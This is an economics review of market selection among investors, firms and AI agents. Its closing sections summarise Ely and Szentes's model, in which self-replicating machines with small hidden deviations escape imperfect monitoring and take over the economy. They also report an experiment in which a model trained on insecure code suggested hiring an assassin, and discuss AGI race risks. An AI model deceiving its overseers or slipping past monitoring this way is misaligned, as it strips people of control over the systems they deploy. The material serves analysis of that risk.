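In a market with only the first two investors, the patient but mistaken one wins. In an example with logarithmic utility, both start with £100. The accurate investor spends £3 and divides the other £97 equally between claims that pay out on heads and claims that pay out on tails. The patient investor spends £1 and puts 55 per cent of the other £99 on heads and the rest on tails. If the coin lands heads, the accurate investor has about £92 and the patient one about £104. If it lands tails, the accurate investor has about £102 and the patient one about £94.

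After one head and one tail, in either order, the accurate investor has gained about 1 per cent relative to the other by betting better but lost about 4 per cent by spending more, so the accurate investor falls further behind over the years. The patient investor could believe that heads had a chance of almost 60 per cent and still win.

If investors with logarithmic utility are equally patient, prices are an average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. As wealth moves between them, this average changes exactly as a probability would under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Prices therefore end up correct if one investor has correct beliefs. If the investors differ in patience, prices no longer follow Bayes's rule, because wealth also shifts towards whoever spends less. When the patient but mistaken investor wins by spending less, prices come to reflect that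 investor's wrong belief, and a claim to £1 on heads ends up costing about 55 per cent of the price of a certain £1.

The proof works like that of Blume and Easley's theorem about firms, with the survival index in place of β × R. Attitudes to risk affect how quickly the loser's spending shrinks, but not which investor loses. A cautious investor may bet less than the Kelly rule recommends, but adjusts saving enough to offset the difference.

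This neutrality between objectives is wider than the one that held for firms. A foundation and a family with the same patience and beliefs have the same index, whatever they want to buy and however much they dislike risk. But a purpose can make people misjudge the odds. Trustees who overestimate a treatment's prospects because they want it to work will have a lower index than equally patient investors who judge it correctly.

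The highest index does not guarantee survival when several investors share it. Their shares of wealth then depend on chance, and one investor can own nearly everything for a time and almost nothing later. If there are more than three possible outcomes each period, an investor whose beliefs lie in the middle of the others' can disappear altogether. This could happen to an investor with correct beliefs who is slightly less patient than several others who are wrong in different directions.

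Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, also found an error in the 2006 article. The article gives a condition for an investor to disappear in a setting with learning and different discount factors, and his counterexample shows that this condition is wrong. The coin example does not depend on it, because that example has fixed beliefs and a separate proof.

### The most patient household

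When all investors have correct beliefs, only differences in patience determine who holds the wealth in the long run. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient members of society would end up with the wealth, and Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In Becker's model, households earn wages and own capital but cannot borrow against future wages. Eventually the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

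This happens because the return on capital falls as capital builds up. A household with a discount factor of 0.95 stops wanting to hold capital when the return stays below about 5.3 per cent, but one with a discount factor of 0.98 keeps saving until the return falls to about 2 per cent, and then spends the whole return.

The household that eventually owns all the capital does not accumulate for ever, because the total amount of capital levels off. If the owner is a foundation, it can pay for its operations out of the return every year without reducing its share.

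### Where the results break down

The ceiling on output matters here, as it did for firms. Suppose output grows by 2 per cent a year. An investor with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.97 needs an interest rate of about 5 per cent to keep up with that growth. A second investor has a discount factor of 0.99 but dislikes uneven spending three times as strongly. The second sees less point in having more money later, when everyone will be richer, and needs about 7 per cent. The less patient investor therefore saves at interest rates that make the more patient one spend, and ends up with the wealth.

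Under the preferences economists usually assume, investors who strongly dislike risk also strongly dislike uneven spending. So Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, finds that less risk-averse investors win in growing economies, other things being equal. His model includes Hongjun Yan's 2008 model as a special case and also allows investors to judge their spending against the general standard of living. Among otherwise identical investors, those who care most about keeping up survive if their shared level of risk aversion is above a certain threshold, and those who care least survive if it is below. What investors want from their wealth can therefore affect who ends up with it, even when they all have the same discount factor and beliefs.

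In *Market Selection*, a 2009 working paper for an article published in 2017, Kogan, Ross and colleagues considered investors who differ only in their beliefs. They found that selection favours accurate investors if total output is bounded. It also favours them in a growing economy if investors' relative risk aversion, meaning their reluctance to risk a given share of their spending, stays within limits. If risk aversion keeps rising as people get richer, a large disagreement may lead to only a small difference in spending, and the mistaken investor can survive. They also show that selection can fail even with preferences very close to the standard ones.

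In models with standard preferences, one number describes both how much investors dislike risk and how willing they are to postpone spending. Recursive preferences separate the two, which gives investors with mistaken beliefs more ways to survive. Optimists may hold more of the risky assets that earn high returns on average. If they are also willing to postpone spending, they save more because they overestimate those returns. With standard preferences, changing the number to strengthen one of these effects weakens the other.

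Missing markets can reward optimism too. Blume and Easley describe an investor who expects too much from an asset, saves too much as a result and comes to dominate the market. In a complete market, accurate investors could take the other side of the bet and profit whenever the optimist was wrong. Without a way to do that, they may find the asset too expensive and rationally spend more now instead, which leaves the optimist with a growing share of the wealth. This may be common, since outsiders often have no way to bet against a private company.

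*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses an evolutionary model to argue that whether less rational investors survive also depends on differences in frictions such as trading costs, and on how they and more rational investors affect each other's returns.

Kuhle (2015) argues in *Darwinian Adverse Selection* that rational investors can die out because they all make the same choice. In his main model, each entrepreneur picks one of two technologies, and those who pick the wrong one go out of business. Rational entrepreneurs always pick the technology that is more likely to succeed. If its chance of success is 90 per cent a year, the chance that any of them are left after 20 years is about 12 per cent. Less rational entrepreneurs are individually more likely to fail, but they spread across both technologies, so some always survive.

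The argument depends on a single bad result causing bankruptcy. An entrepreneur who could put a little money into the second technology would survive every year, and would do so under the Kelly rule if each technology paid nothing when the other succeeded. In Kuhle's stock-market version, rational investors diversify, but a large enough market fall still bankrupts them all. This is a reasonable warning about investors with debts or minimum-return targets, but it is less persuasive for those who can wait for prices to recover.

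### Slow selection and influence on prices

Selection works faster when investors bet more often. If two equally patient investors bet on a fair coin and one believes it has a 55 per cent chance of landing heads, it typically takes about 900 tosses for the mistaken investor's share of their combined wealth to fall from half to 1 per cent. That is about 900 years at one toss a year, longer than almost any fortune lasts, but less than four years at 250 tosses a year.

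The frequency of betting also affects who wins. If the investors in the table bet once a year, the patient one beats the accurate one, because mistakes are rare but spending continues all year. If they bet five or more times a year, the accurate investor wins, because the other loses more through mistakes than it saves by spending less. A trading firm that makes many independent bets a day therefore depends much more on accuracy than a foundation that makes one large investment every few years.

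Luck can hide selection for a long time. Even after 100 annual tosses, the accurate investor has about a one-in-fifteen chance of being ahead of the patient one. Investors may also change their beliefs before they lose much money. Blume and Easley suggest that people in small, slow markets such as local housing may learn from one another faster than they trade, so imitation matters more there. They expect the movement of wealth between investors to matter more in large financial markets.

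Investors can also lose nearly all their wealth and still influence prices. Kogan and colleagues found this in a 2006 model where investors spend nothing until a final date, and their later work extends the result to investors who spend along the way. An investor's influence on prices depends on how much their share of total spending fluctuates, not on its size. A firm with unrealistic backers might therefore keep raising money on good terms for longer than the backers' shrinking wealth would suggest. Mistaken investors can also survive without having a lasting effect on prices.

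### Investors who learn

Investors usually learn from experience. Blume and Easley found that, other things being equal, complete markets favour investors who start with a set of possible models that includes the true one and update the models' probabilities by Bayes's rule. Among these Bayesian investors, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate have an advantage because they learn faster.

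*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesians with the "no-regret" learners of computer science. Regret is the difference between the growth in an investor's log wealth and the growth the best fixed investment rule, chosen with hindsight, would have achieved. No-regret learners adjust their portfolios so that their average regret per round tends to zero, and they don't need a correct list of models to do this. Computer scientists have usually considered a learner successful if its average regret tends to zero.

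No-regret learning may not be enough for an investor to survive in a competitive market. Easley and colleagues prove that an investor survives if and only if their regret stays within a constant of every rival's. A Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the truth has constant expected regret. A no-regret learner's regret may grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but the learner's share of wealth still shrinks to zero against such a Bayesian. If the learner's regret exceeds the Bayesian's by half that logarithm, the learner's wealth relative to the Bayesian's falls to a tenth after 100 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000.

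Bayesians lose this advantage if they make even small persistent mistakes. Suppose the closest model on a Bayesian's list gives heads a 55 per cent chance when the coin is fair. The investor settles on that model and loses about 0.5 per cent a round relative to someone who knows the odds. After roughly 640 rounds, the same no-regret learner is ahead. Easley and colleagues also show that tiny random errors in updating are enough to make a Bayesian disappear from a market with a no-regret learner. A change in the true odds can be almost as damaging, because the Bayesian may already have practically ruled out the model that is now correct.

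They propose two remedies. The first is to stop the probability of any model from falling too close to zero. This keeps regret constant when the odds are stable and lets the investor recover when the odds change. The second is to follow the Bayesian strategy while simulating a no-regret learner, and to switch to the learner's strategy if it does much better.

Investors in this model reinvest all their wealth, so patience has no effect. If they spent some of it, a difference in patience would eventually matter more than a logarithmic difference in learning, because it would reduce the less patient investor's relative wealth at a steady rate. By the arithmetic above, with one round a year, a no-regret learner with a discount factor of 0.99 would typically overtake a perfect Bayesian with a discount factor of 0.97 after about 120 years.

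## Theory: rivalry among a few large firms

In most of the models so far, each firm or investor is too small for its rivals to notice. When a few large firms share a market, a firm that expands also lowers the price its rivals receive. It can then gain from a move that would only cost it money in a crowded market, provided its rivals give way or lose more than it does.

Suppose two spectacle makers supply a whole country. The profit on each pair, in pounds, is 12 minus the two firms' total output in millions of pairs. If both make 4 million pairs, the profit is £4 a pair and each firm earns £16 million. Neither can do better alone, since a firm that switched to 3 or 5 million pairs would earn £15 million. Economists call this Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the price adjusts until everything sells. The model suits industries in which firms have to build capacity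 long before they sell anything.

### A visible commitment to growth

Now suppose that the first firm is visibly committed to growth and will make 6 million pairs whatever happens. The rival's best reply is to cut its output to 3 million. Profit falls to £3 a pair, so the first firm earns £18 million and the rival £9 million. The first firm earns more than it would have if it had put profit ahead of growth.

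Owners who care only about profit may therefore want a manager who cares about something else, because rivals respond to the manager's goal in a way that raises the firm's profit. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers made the argument in 1985. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) worked out which goals owners would choose. In their model, each owner ties the manager's bonus to a weighted average of profit and sales revenue. The managers learn each other's contracts and then decide how much to produce.

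Suppose spectacles cost £8 a pair to make and sell for £20 minus £1 for every million pairs produced in total. This gives the same profit as before. A manager whose bonus is weighted 62.5 per cent on profit and 37.5 per cent on revenue counts only 62.5 per cent of the cost, or £5 a pair. Against a rival manager who maximises profit, this manager will make 6 million pairs.

The rival's owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best contract given the other's, both put 70 per cent of the weight on profit and 30 per cent on revenue. Each firm then makes 4.8 million pairs and earns about £11.5 million, down from the original £16 million. But an owner who alone went back to rewarding only profit would earn about £10.2 million, so the growth goals persist.

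Growth bonuses for managers do not protect inefficient firms. If the first firm could make spectacles for £7 a pair instead of £8, it would have 56 per cent of the market with profit-maximising managers and 60 per cent with managers on growth bonuses.

The result reverses when firms sell different styles of spectacles and compete on price. Each owner then wants the rival to charge more, and a manager who visibly keeps prices high encourages it to. Fershtman and Judd found that owners would reward managers for profit and penalise them for sales, and that both firms would earn more than ordinary profit maximisers. Sklivas (1987) independently reached both conclusions. Rivalry thus favours a growth goal only if rivals back down when a firm expands.

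The effect also requires a small number of rival firms. With ten firms in the example, owners would put 87 per cent of the weight on profit, and with a hundred, more than 98 per cent. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it has no reason to distort the manager's goal. Uncertainty also weakens the effect, because an owner who sets a growth bonus before knowing the firm's costs will often push output to the wrong level.

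### Doing worse and still beating a rival

The growth-minded firm earned more because its rival cut output. If the rival had stayed at 4 million pairs, the profit would have been £2 a pair, and the growth-minded firm would have earned £12 million against the rival's £8 million. Expanding would then have reduced its own profit by £4 million and its rival's by £8 million.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this possibility against Milton Friedman's claim that profit maximisation sums up what a firm needs to survive. A firm with market power that sacrifices some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it can still be more likely to survive than the competitors it has harmed. Schaffer called such behaviour "spiteful". In the spectacle market, a firm gets the largest profit lead over its rival by making 6 million pairs, however many the rival makes. If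 both firms care only about this lead, each makes 6 million pairs and neither earns a profit.

Whether spite helps a firm depends on which firms it has to beat. If a bank will lend to only one of the two spectacle makers and picks the more profitable, the spiteful firm gets the loan, because it earns £12 million and its rival earns £8 million. An investor who can put money into any industry would compare the £12 million with the £16 million that similar firms earn elsewhere, and would probably avoid both spectacle makers.

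Firms can reach the same outcome without spite, by copying success. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) models a few firms that tend to imitate successful behaviour and occasionally try something else. In the long run, they all produce the output that would maximise profit if each firm took the price as given, as a tiny firm would. In the example, each firm produces 6 million pairs and earns no profit.

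Both firms start at 4 million pairs, and one happens to try 6 million. It earns £12 million while the other earns £8 million, so the other copies it and both firms' profits fall to zero. If one then tries 5 million, it earns £5 million but its rival earns £6 million, so the rival still appears to be the one to copy. If it tries 7 million, it loses £7 million and its rival only £6 million. Whatever either firm tries, the one that stayed at 6 million does better. Alchian had described imitation as a substitute for calculating the best action, but here it makes both firms poorer.

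Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to several other kinds of rivalry, including contests in which spending more raises the chance of winning. Suppose two companies compete for a patent worth £100 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Profit maximisers would spend £25 million each and gain £25 million each on average. Companies that copied whoever was doing better would move towards spending £50 million each and gaining nothing on average.

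*Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) showed that Vega Redondo's result fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. Suppose one spectacle maker's costs are a penny a pair lower than its rival's. If it cuts output from 6 million pairs to 5.9 million, it still earns slightly more than its rival, because its cost advantage outweighs the effect of selling less. The rival therefore copies the cut. Small changes like this can take the two firms to any common output, although people in laboratory markets stayed close to Vega Redondo's prediction.

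### Whether rivals can see the goal

A commitment to growth raises profit only if rivals know about it and believe it. If the rival expects the growth-minded firm to make the usual 4 million pairs, and so makes 4 million itself, the firm earns £12 million by making 6 million, instead of £16 million by making 4 million. The commitment also has to be hard to reverse. Once the rival has cut its output to 3 million, the first firm's owner could earn £20.25 million by secretly telling the manager to produce 4.5 million instead of 6 million, so a rival that suspects this will happen has no reason to cut its output that far.

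Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that in almost every strategic situation, a player can increase its own payoff by pursuing some goal other than maximising that payoff, because opponents see the goal and change their behaviour in response. Selection that rewards actual payoffs will therefore not eliminate all such goals, and they can persist even if opponents observe them imperfectly.

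In the same year, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied what happens when nobody can see anyone else's goals. An outcome can then last only if no player could earn more by changing its own action. In the spectacle market, that outcome is each firm making 4 million pairs. An owner may privately want something other than profit, but a firm that acts on that goal will earn less than firms that maximise profit. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, players come from a large population and meet at random, so one player's spite hardly lowers the average payoff it is compared with. By contrast, the advantage of spite in Schaffer's model depends on there being only a few firms.

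In their model, when all players can see one another's goals, the lasting outcomes are those that are best for the players jointly. The two spectacle makers would each produce 3 million pairs and earn £18 million. This differs from Fershtman and Judd's result because the players can have any goals, including a wish to cooperate only with others who will do the same. Visible goals can therefore lead firms to restrain output as well as to compete aggressively, and the restraint would raise prices for customers.

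Some evidence from companies suggests that visibility matters. Bloomfield found in a University of Chicago dissertation that firms adjusted their production when rivals disclosed that they paid managers partly on revenue, and found no similar evidence when the contracts were undisclosed. This evidence is descriptive and does not prove that the contracts caused the response. Charitable owners may have an advantage in making their commitments visible, because a foundation's charter is often public and difficult to change, but the charter usually sets out what the money is for rather than how much the firm will produce.

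### Reserves and skilled staff

So far the firms have competed through output. They can also use accumulated resources to weaken a rival directly, and this form of rivalry comes closest to rewarding accumulation for its own sake.

Suppose that each spectacle maker also has fixed costs of £4 million a year, so that each earns £12 million a year in normal competition. If the first firm floods the market with 10 million pairs, its rival's best response is to make 1 million pairs at a profit of £1 each, and it loses £3 million a year after fixed costs. The first firm still earns £6 million. A rival with reserves of £6 million goes out of business after two years, and the first firm then has a monopoly that earns £32 million a year.

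The attack fails if investors are ready to rescue the rival, as they might be with Dutta and Radner's firms, so a firm that expects a rescue has no reason to attack. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein explained in 1990 why investors may refuse. When investors cannot check a firm's true profits, its managers can report poor results and keep the difference, so investors protect themselves by making further funding depend on good results. This gives managers a reason to be honest, but it also lets a rich competitor cut off the firm's funding by causing bad results. Investors could promise more lenient funding to discourage attacks, but that would make it easier for managers to cheat them.

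Reserves protect a firm in this way whatever its owners want the money for. A firm is an easier target if a family takes out most of its earnings than if a foundation leaves them in. Limited reserves are enough, though. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, about £50 million would let the rival hold out long enough to make any attack of this kind unprofitable. The attacker also gains less if a new firm can enter once the old one has gone.

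Skilled staff can serve the same purpose. Suppose the first firm hires away its rival's best lens designers but gives them nothing useful to do, and the rival's costs rise by £3 a pair. Ignoring fixed costs, the first firm's profit rises from £16 million to £25 million, while the rival's falls to £4 million. The designers are worth £9 million to the first firm, but the rival would pay up to £12 million to keep them. Hiring them to raise the rival's costs therefore works only if the rival is short of cash or slow to respond. A firm that cared only about its profit lead would value the designers at £21 million and outbid a rival that cared about profit.

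### Rising outlays and feedback from data

Larger markets usually have room for more firms. If entering the spectacle market costs each firm £16 million, two firms can just cover that cost. With a hundred times as many customers, there would be room for 29. John Sutton argued in 1991 that a larger market does not make room for more firms where spending on research or advertising makes a product more attractive to most buyers. As the market grows, each firm has more to gain by outspending the others, so the spending needed to compete grows too. If each firm's cost also rose a hundredfold, to £1.6 billion, there would still be room for only two firms.

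A firm in such an industry has to raise large sums whatever its purpose, but escalation also uses up resources. In the example, both firms spend everything they earn on staying in the market, so neither gets richer. Escalation slows when extra spending no longer improves the product much, or when customers want such different things that one expensive product cannot win most of them.

Cheap imitation also limits a leading firm's advantage. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that this applies to general-purpose AI models. Training the best model is very expensive, but about six months later other developers can train an equally good one for a fraction of the cost. Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue, because each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power, while better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed to match an existing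 model. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose v3 model followed OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Data can give a leading firm another advantage. Customers produce data, the firm uses the data to improve its product, and the better product attracts more customers. Maryam Farboodi and co-authors modelled this process in 2019 and found that it helps large firms grow larger. Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish between learning from all customers together, which improves the product for everyone, and learning from one customer's repeated use, which mainly gives that customer a reason to stay. In their model, the value of a lead in data depends on how soon the firms stop learning from additional data.

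Diminishing returns usually set in because much of the value of data comes from better predictions. Suppose that a spectacle maker's typical error in predicting demand is 10 divided by the square root of the number of past sales it can study. With 100 past sales its error is 1, and a rival with four times as much data has an error 0.5 smaller. With 10,000 past sales its error is 0.1, and a rival with four times as much data has an error only 0.05 smaller. Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp similarly argue that more data alone cannot keep an economy growing for ever, because no forecast can be better than perfect.

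Goldstein and Salib add that user data have become less important in AI. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and learns from the attempts that succeed. The companies compete to build good environments, so having many users is less of an advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that the market will tip towards whoever has the most users, but environments require engineers and computing power, so the competition may simply shift from one resource to another.

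A leader can also extend its lead by reinvesting the returns from it. RAND, a US research organisation, modelled competition in AI between blocs rather than firms. In some of its simulations, one bloc's widespread use of AI generates returns that fund further investment, until the others can no longer catch up. Under other assumptions, the blocs converge. RAND stresses that many of the key factors are uncertain.

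### Racing to be first

Firms six months behind the leader keep prices down, but they don't threaten it if most of the value goes to whichever firm arrives first. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model such a race, in which the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

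If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger proportion into speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the risk that it leads to catastrophe rises. A firm that slows down for safety reduces only its own chance of winning, but shares the benefit with all its rivals.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an invented example, two firms race for AGI, which is worth £100 billion to the first to reach it if no catastrophe follows. A catastrophe has a probability of 30 per cent and would cost each firm the equivalent of £300 billion. Even a firm that was certain to win would expect to lose £20 billion. If both race with equal chances, each expects to lose £55 billion. But a firm that withdraws while its rival continues expects to lose £90 billion, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe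 with no chance of the prize. Both therefore continue, although both would be better off if neither did.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning further. Every firm faces the same risk whether it stays in the race or withdraws, so the risk cancels out of its decision, and a worse catastrophe does not deter it. In the example, the expected damage is £90 billion either way, and only the firm's chance of winning the prize differs.

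The argument depends on the assumption that the firm's own decision does not affect the risk. If withdrawing reduced the probability of catastrophe from 30 to 20 per cent, the firm would still narrowly prefer to race, but it would withdraw if the probability fell below about 18 per cent. Danger can also stop a race in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. They can race perpetually only if the risk is low. Observability matters here too, because restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities.

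In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the economists work, extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. Policies that can help in some circumstances include consolidation, limits on resources and a cautious public project.

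In the model, firms also have a reason to commit visibly to caution. If one firm can convince the others that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. This resembles Fershtman and Judd's price competition, in which owners gain by restraining their managers. The spectacle makers gain from committing to growth because their rivals retreat, whereas in this race a commitment to speed would make rivals speed up.

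How well the model applies to real companies depends on its assumptions, especially that being first is enormously valuable and that spending on safety slows a firm down. If customers paid more for reliable systems, some safety work would help a firm compete. The model explains how firms that fear a catastrophe could still race towards it, as some AI leaders appear to do, but it does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

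### What market power allows

A firm that outlasts its rivals can raise prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) point to concentration in advanced chips, in AI models and in the channels through which AI reaches customers. They model a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier, which charges every business an access fee and a fee for each use. The usage fees raise businesses' costs, and the access fee reduces the number that can survive. If the access fee equals a business's other fixed costs, half as many businesses can operate at any given level of national income as without the fee.

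The supplier typically raises the fees until businesses are almost indifferent between using AI and doing without it. If the government caps one fee, the supplier raises the other. Workers displaced by AI can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". Their wages fall when businesses adopt AI, and a later increase in its price makes goods more expensive without bringing their jobs back. Open models and fast followers could limit these fees, so it matters whether Goldstein and Salib are right about the cost of catching up.

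Market power also gives the people who control a firm more freedom to pursue objectives other than profit. A spectacle maker with a monopoly earns the most, £36 million before fixed costs, by making 6 million pairs. It could instead make 9 million, sell them at a lower price and still earn £27 million. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate how an AI company with a social purpose should use this freedom when setting prices. A company that values general welfare should charge less than a profit maximiser, while one that wants to protect jobs should charge more in the short run, especially if its AI may displace low-paid workers. Restrepo advises the AI company Anthropic on economics. Athey and Scott Morton raise the possibility that a hostile country gains control of a dominant supplier and uses it to weaken industries in the countries that depend on that supplier.

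## Theory: how AI agents differ from firms and investors

In the models so far, competitors own the wealth they compete with, but AI agents usually work with somebody else's money. In 2023, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing an AI agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months (quoted in Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*). An investor who managed this would have $1 million to invest next, but the agent's earnings would belong to whoever set the task. That owner could leave the whole sum with the agent, withdraw the profit, or switch to a cheaper agent.

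### What selection acts on

| | Investor | Firm | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the wealth | The investor | The firm, and through it the firm's owners | Whoever deploys the agent |
| How much leaves as spending or payouts | As much as the investor chooses to spend | As much as managers and owners decide to pay out | The agent buys nothing for itself, but it uses computing power and its owner can withdraw every gain |
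| How faithfully behaviour passes to copies | Heirs and imitators copy loosely | New branches and rival firms copy routines imperfectly | Software copies exactly, though updates and new instructions change what it does |
| How fast generations turn over | Decades | Years or decades | Minutes for a copy, months for a new model |
| Who chooses which variants spread | Nobody has to, because gains compound | Customers, lenders and shareholders | Developers, customers and sometimes other AI systems |
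| Whether others can observe the objective | Seldom | Partly, through charters and contracts | Developers can inspect the software but cannot read the goal from it |

The difference in the first row matters most. An investor keeps its gains and can compound them, but an AI agent's share of the market grows only if its owner leaves more capital with it or people deploy more copies.

The share of profit that owners withdraw determines how much capital an agent manages, just as it determined how large the spectacle firms grew. If the owner of a trading agent withdraws all the profit, the agent's capital will not grow, however well it trades.

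The number of copies of an AI agent depends on how much its users gain after paying for it. One agent might earn its user £200 a month and cost £50 to run, while another earns £170 and costs £10. Users keep £150 with the first and £160 with the second, so the second should spread further, although it earns less.

Capital and copies can also grow together. If a copy costs £1,000 a year to run and brings in £1,100, an owner who spends all the revenue on running copies will have 10 per cent more of them each year, as long as there is work for them to do. The agent is then like a machine in a firm that grows from its own earnings, and the owner's decision to reinvest still drives the growth.

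Exact copying may benefit the firms that use AI agents more than the agents themselves. A chain of opticians cannot duplicate its best branch manager, but it could install the same AI manager in 500 branches overnight. Since the 1930s, economists have explained the limits on firm size partly by the difficulty of coordinating people. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may escape these limits, because they can exchange information almost instantly and developers could design them not to shirk. An improvement in one agent can also spread to every other agent in the firm. Hadfield and Koh also expect agents to keep learning from additional data after people would have stopped, which would weaken the diminishing returns that usually limit a lead in data. These effects are still conjecture, but they would make firms larger whatever their owners' objectives.

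Copies of an AI agent also share its faults. Hadfield and Koh mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. Kuhle's rational entrepreneurs died out because they all made the same choice, and a thousand copies of one agent could fail together for the same reason. If every firm used identical copies, selection would have no variants to act on.

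An AI agent's spread may depend on which agents other people have already deployed. In Hadfield and Koh's example, one type of agent works best alongside others of its own type, so each sale makes the next one easier. Another type might do well by exploiting the popular type, but would lose its advantage as that type disappeared. A developer could even supply competing shops with agents that are good at keeping prices high together.

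### Goals that nobody can read

Developers train AI agents by rewarding behaviour, but they cannot be sure what goal the training has produced. Hadfield and Koh compare this to writing an employment contract that cannot cover every situation. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a language model to write computer code with security flaws. When a user complained about their spouse, the trained model suggested hiring an assassin.

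This complicates strategic delegation, in which a firm gains by giving its manager a goal that rivals can see. In principle an AI agent is an ideal delegate, because its owner can choose its preferences more freely than those of a human manager. Agents that can read each other's source code could also make commitments that people cannot. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player would normally do better by betraying the other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two programs can cooperate in this situation if each can base its choice on the other's code. But a rival cannot tell from a large neural network's code what the network will do, so it may have more reason to trust a foundation's charter than an AI agent's instructions.

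### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, analyse how hidden behaviour of this kind could affect a competitive economy. In their model, machines run on a fixed supply of electricity and last for one round of production. Each machine turns its first h units of output into new machines and the rest into consumption goods for people. Its software consists only of the number h, which it copies onto every machine it makes. People own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets, but they cannot change the software.

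In an invented example that follows this design, a machine that receives e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. With 1 million units of electricity, people can consume the most when there are 1 million machines. Each machine then gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output. One unit replaces the machine, and people consume the other. The efficient machine therefore has h = 1. The same electricity could also run 3 million machines, but each would produce only one unit of output, which would all go into replacing the machine, so people would consume nothing.

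A copying error then creates a few machines with h = 1.1. Each makes 1.1 new machines and 0.9 consumption goods. If nobody can tell these machines from the others, firms give them the same electricity, and their number grows by 10 per cent a generation while the efficient machines only replace themselves. A firm that owns one has no reason to object if a new machine sells for the same price as a consumption good. The machines have no goals and spread because they make more copies than the efficient ones do.

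With perfect transparency, each type of machine can have its own price, and Ely and Szentes show that prices can then stop self-promoting machines from spreading. Suppose machines with h above 1 sell for nothing. A firm that runs an h = 1.1 machine earns 0.9 from consumption goods and pays 1 for electricity, so it does better to leave the machine unplugged. But they prove only that some set of prices keeps these machines out. Even with transparency, if machines of every type sold for the same price as consumption goods, all markets would clear and the self-promoting machines would still take over.

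### Why small deviations escape

Most of the paper concerns the case between full transparency and none. Before buying a machine, people see an imperfect measurement of how many machines the seller produced. The error is never larger than some limit, a. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, so any reading from 1 − a to 1 + a could have come from an efficient machine, and buyers treat all such machines alike. Only a reading above 1 + a exposes a machine that makes too many copies. Even if buyers then scrap all the copies, the machine's numbers multiply in each generation by

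h × the probability that the reading does not exceed 1 + a.

If the limit is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer towards it, buyers detect a machine that makes 5 per cent too many copies about 12.5 per cent of the time. Its numbers multiply by 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, so it dies out. Buyers detect a machine that makes 1 per cent too many copies only 0.5 per cent of the time. Its numbers multiply by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so it spreads.

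Halving the deviation halves the advantage in copying but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter. A small enough deviation is therefore worthwhile, however precise the measurement. Ely and Szentes conclude that without perfect transparency every efficient equilibrium is unstable, and that the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

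The theorem gives no timescale for this process. In the example, a machine that makes 1 per cent too many copies doubles its numbers about every 140 generations. If the measurement were ten times as precise and buyers scrapped every exposed machine, even the fastest-growing variant would need about 14,000 generations to double. With a new generation every day, the doubling time would rise from about five months to 38 years. Better monitoring cannot stop the process in this model, but it could delay it long enough for people to take other action.

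The proof also requires the likelihood of an error to fall towards zero as its size approaches the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect the machine with 1 per cent too many copies about 5 per cent of the time, and scrapping the copies would be enough to make that machine die out. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that the distribution of errors has no sudden jumps. Real monitoring may have such jumps, since auditors often set a sharp threshold and inspect everything above it.

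A more important assumption is that machines install their own software, so a faulty machine passes its fault to every descendant. If people instead installed a checked copy on each new machine, the fault would last for one generation. AI companies can do this today by deploying copies from a stored original, although the protection weakens if AI systems write and test their own successors.

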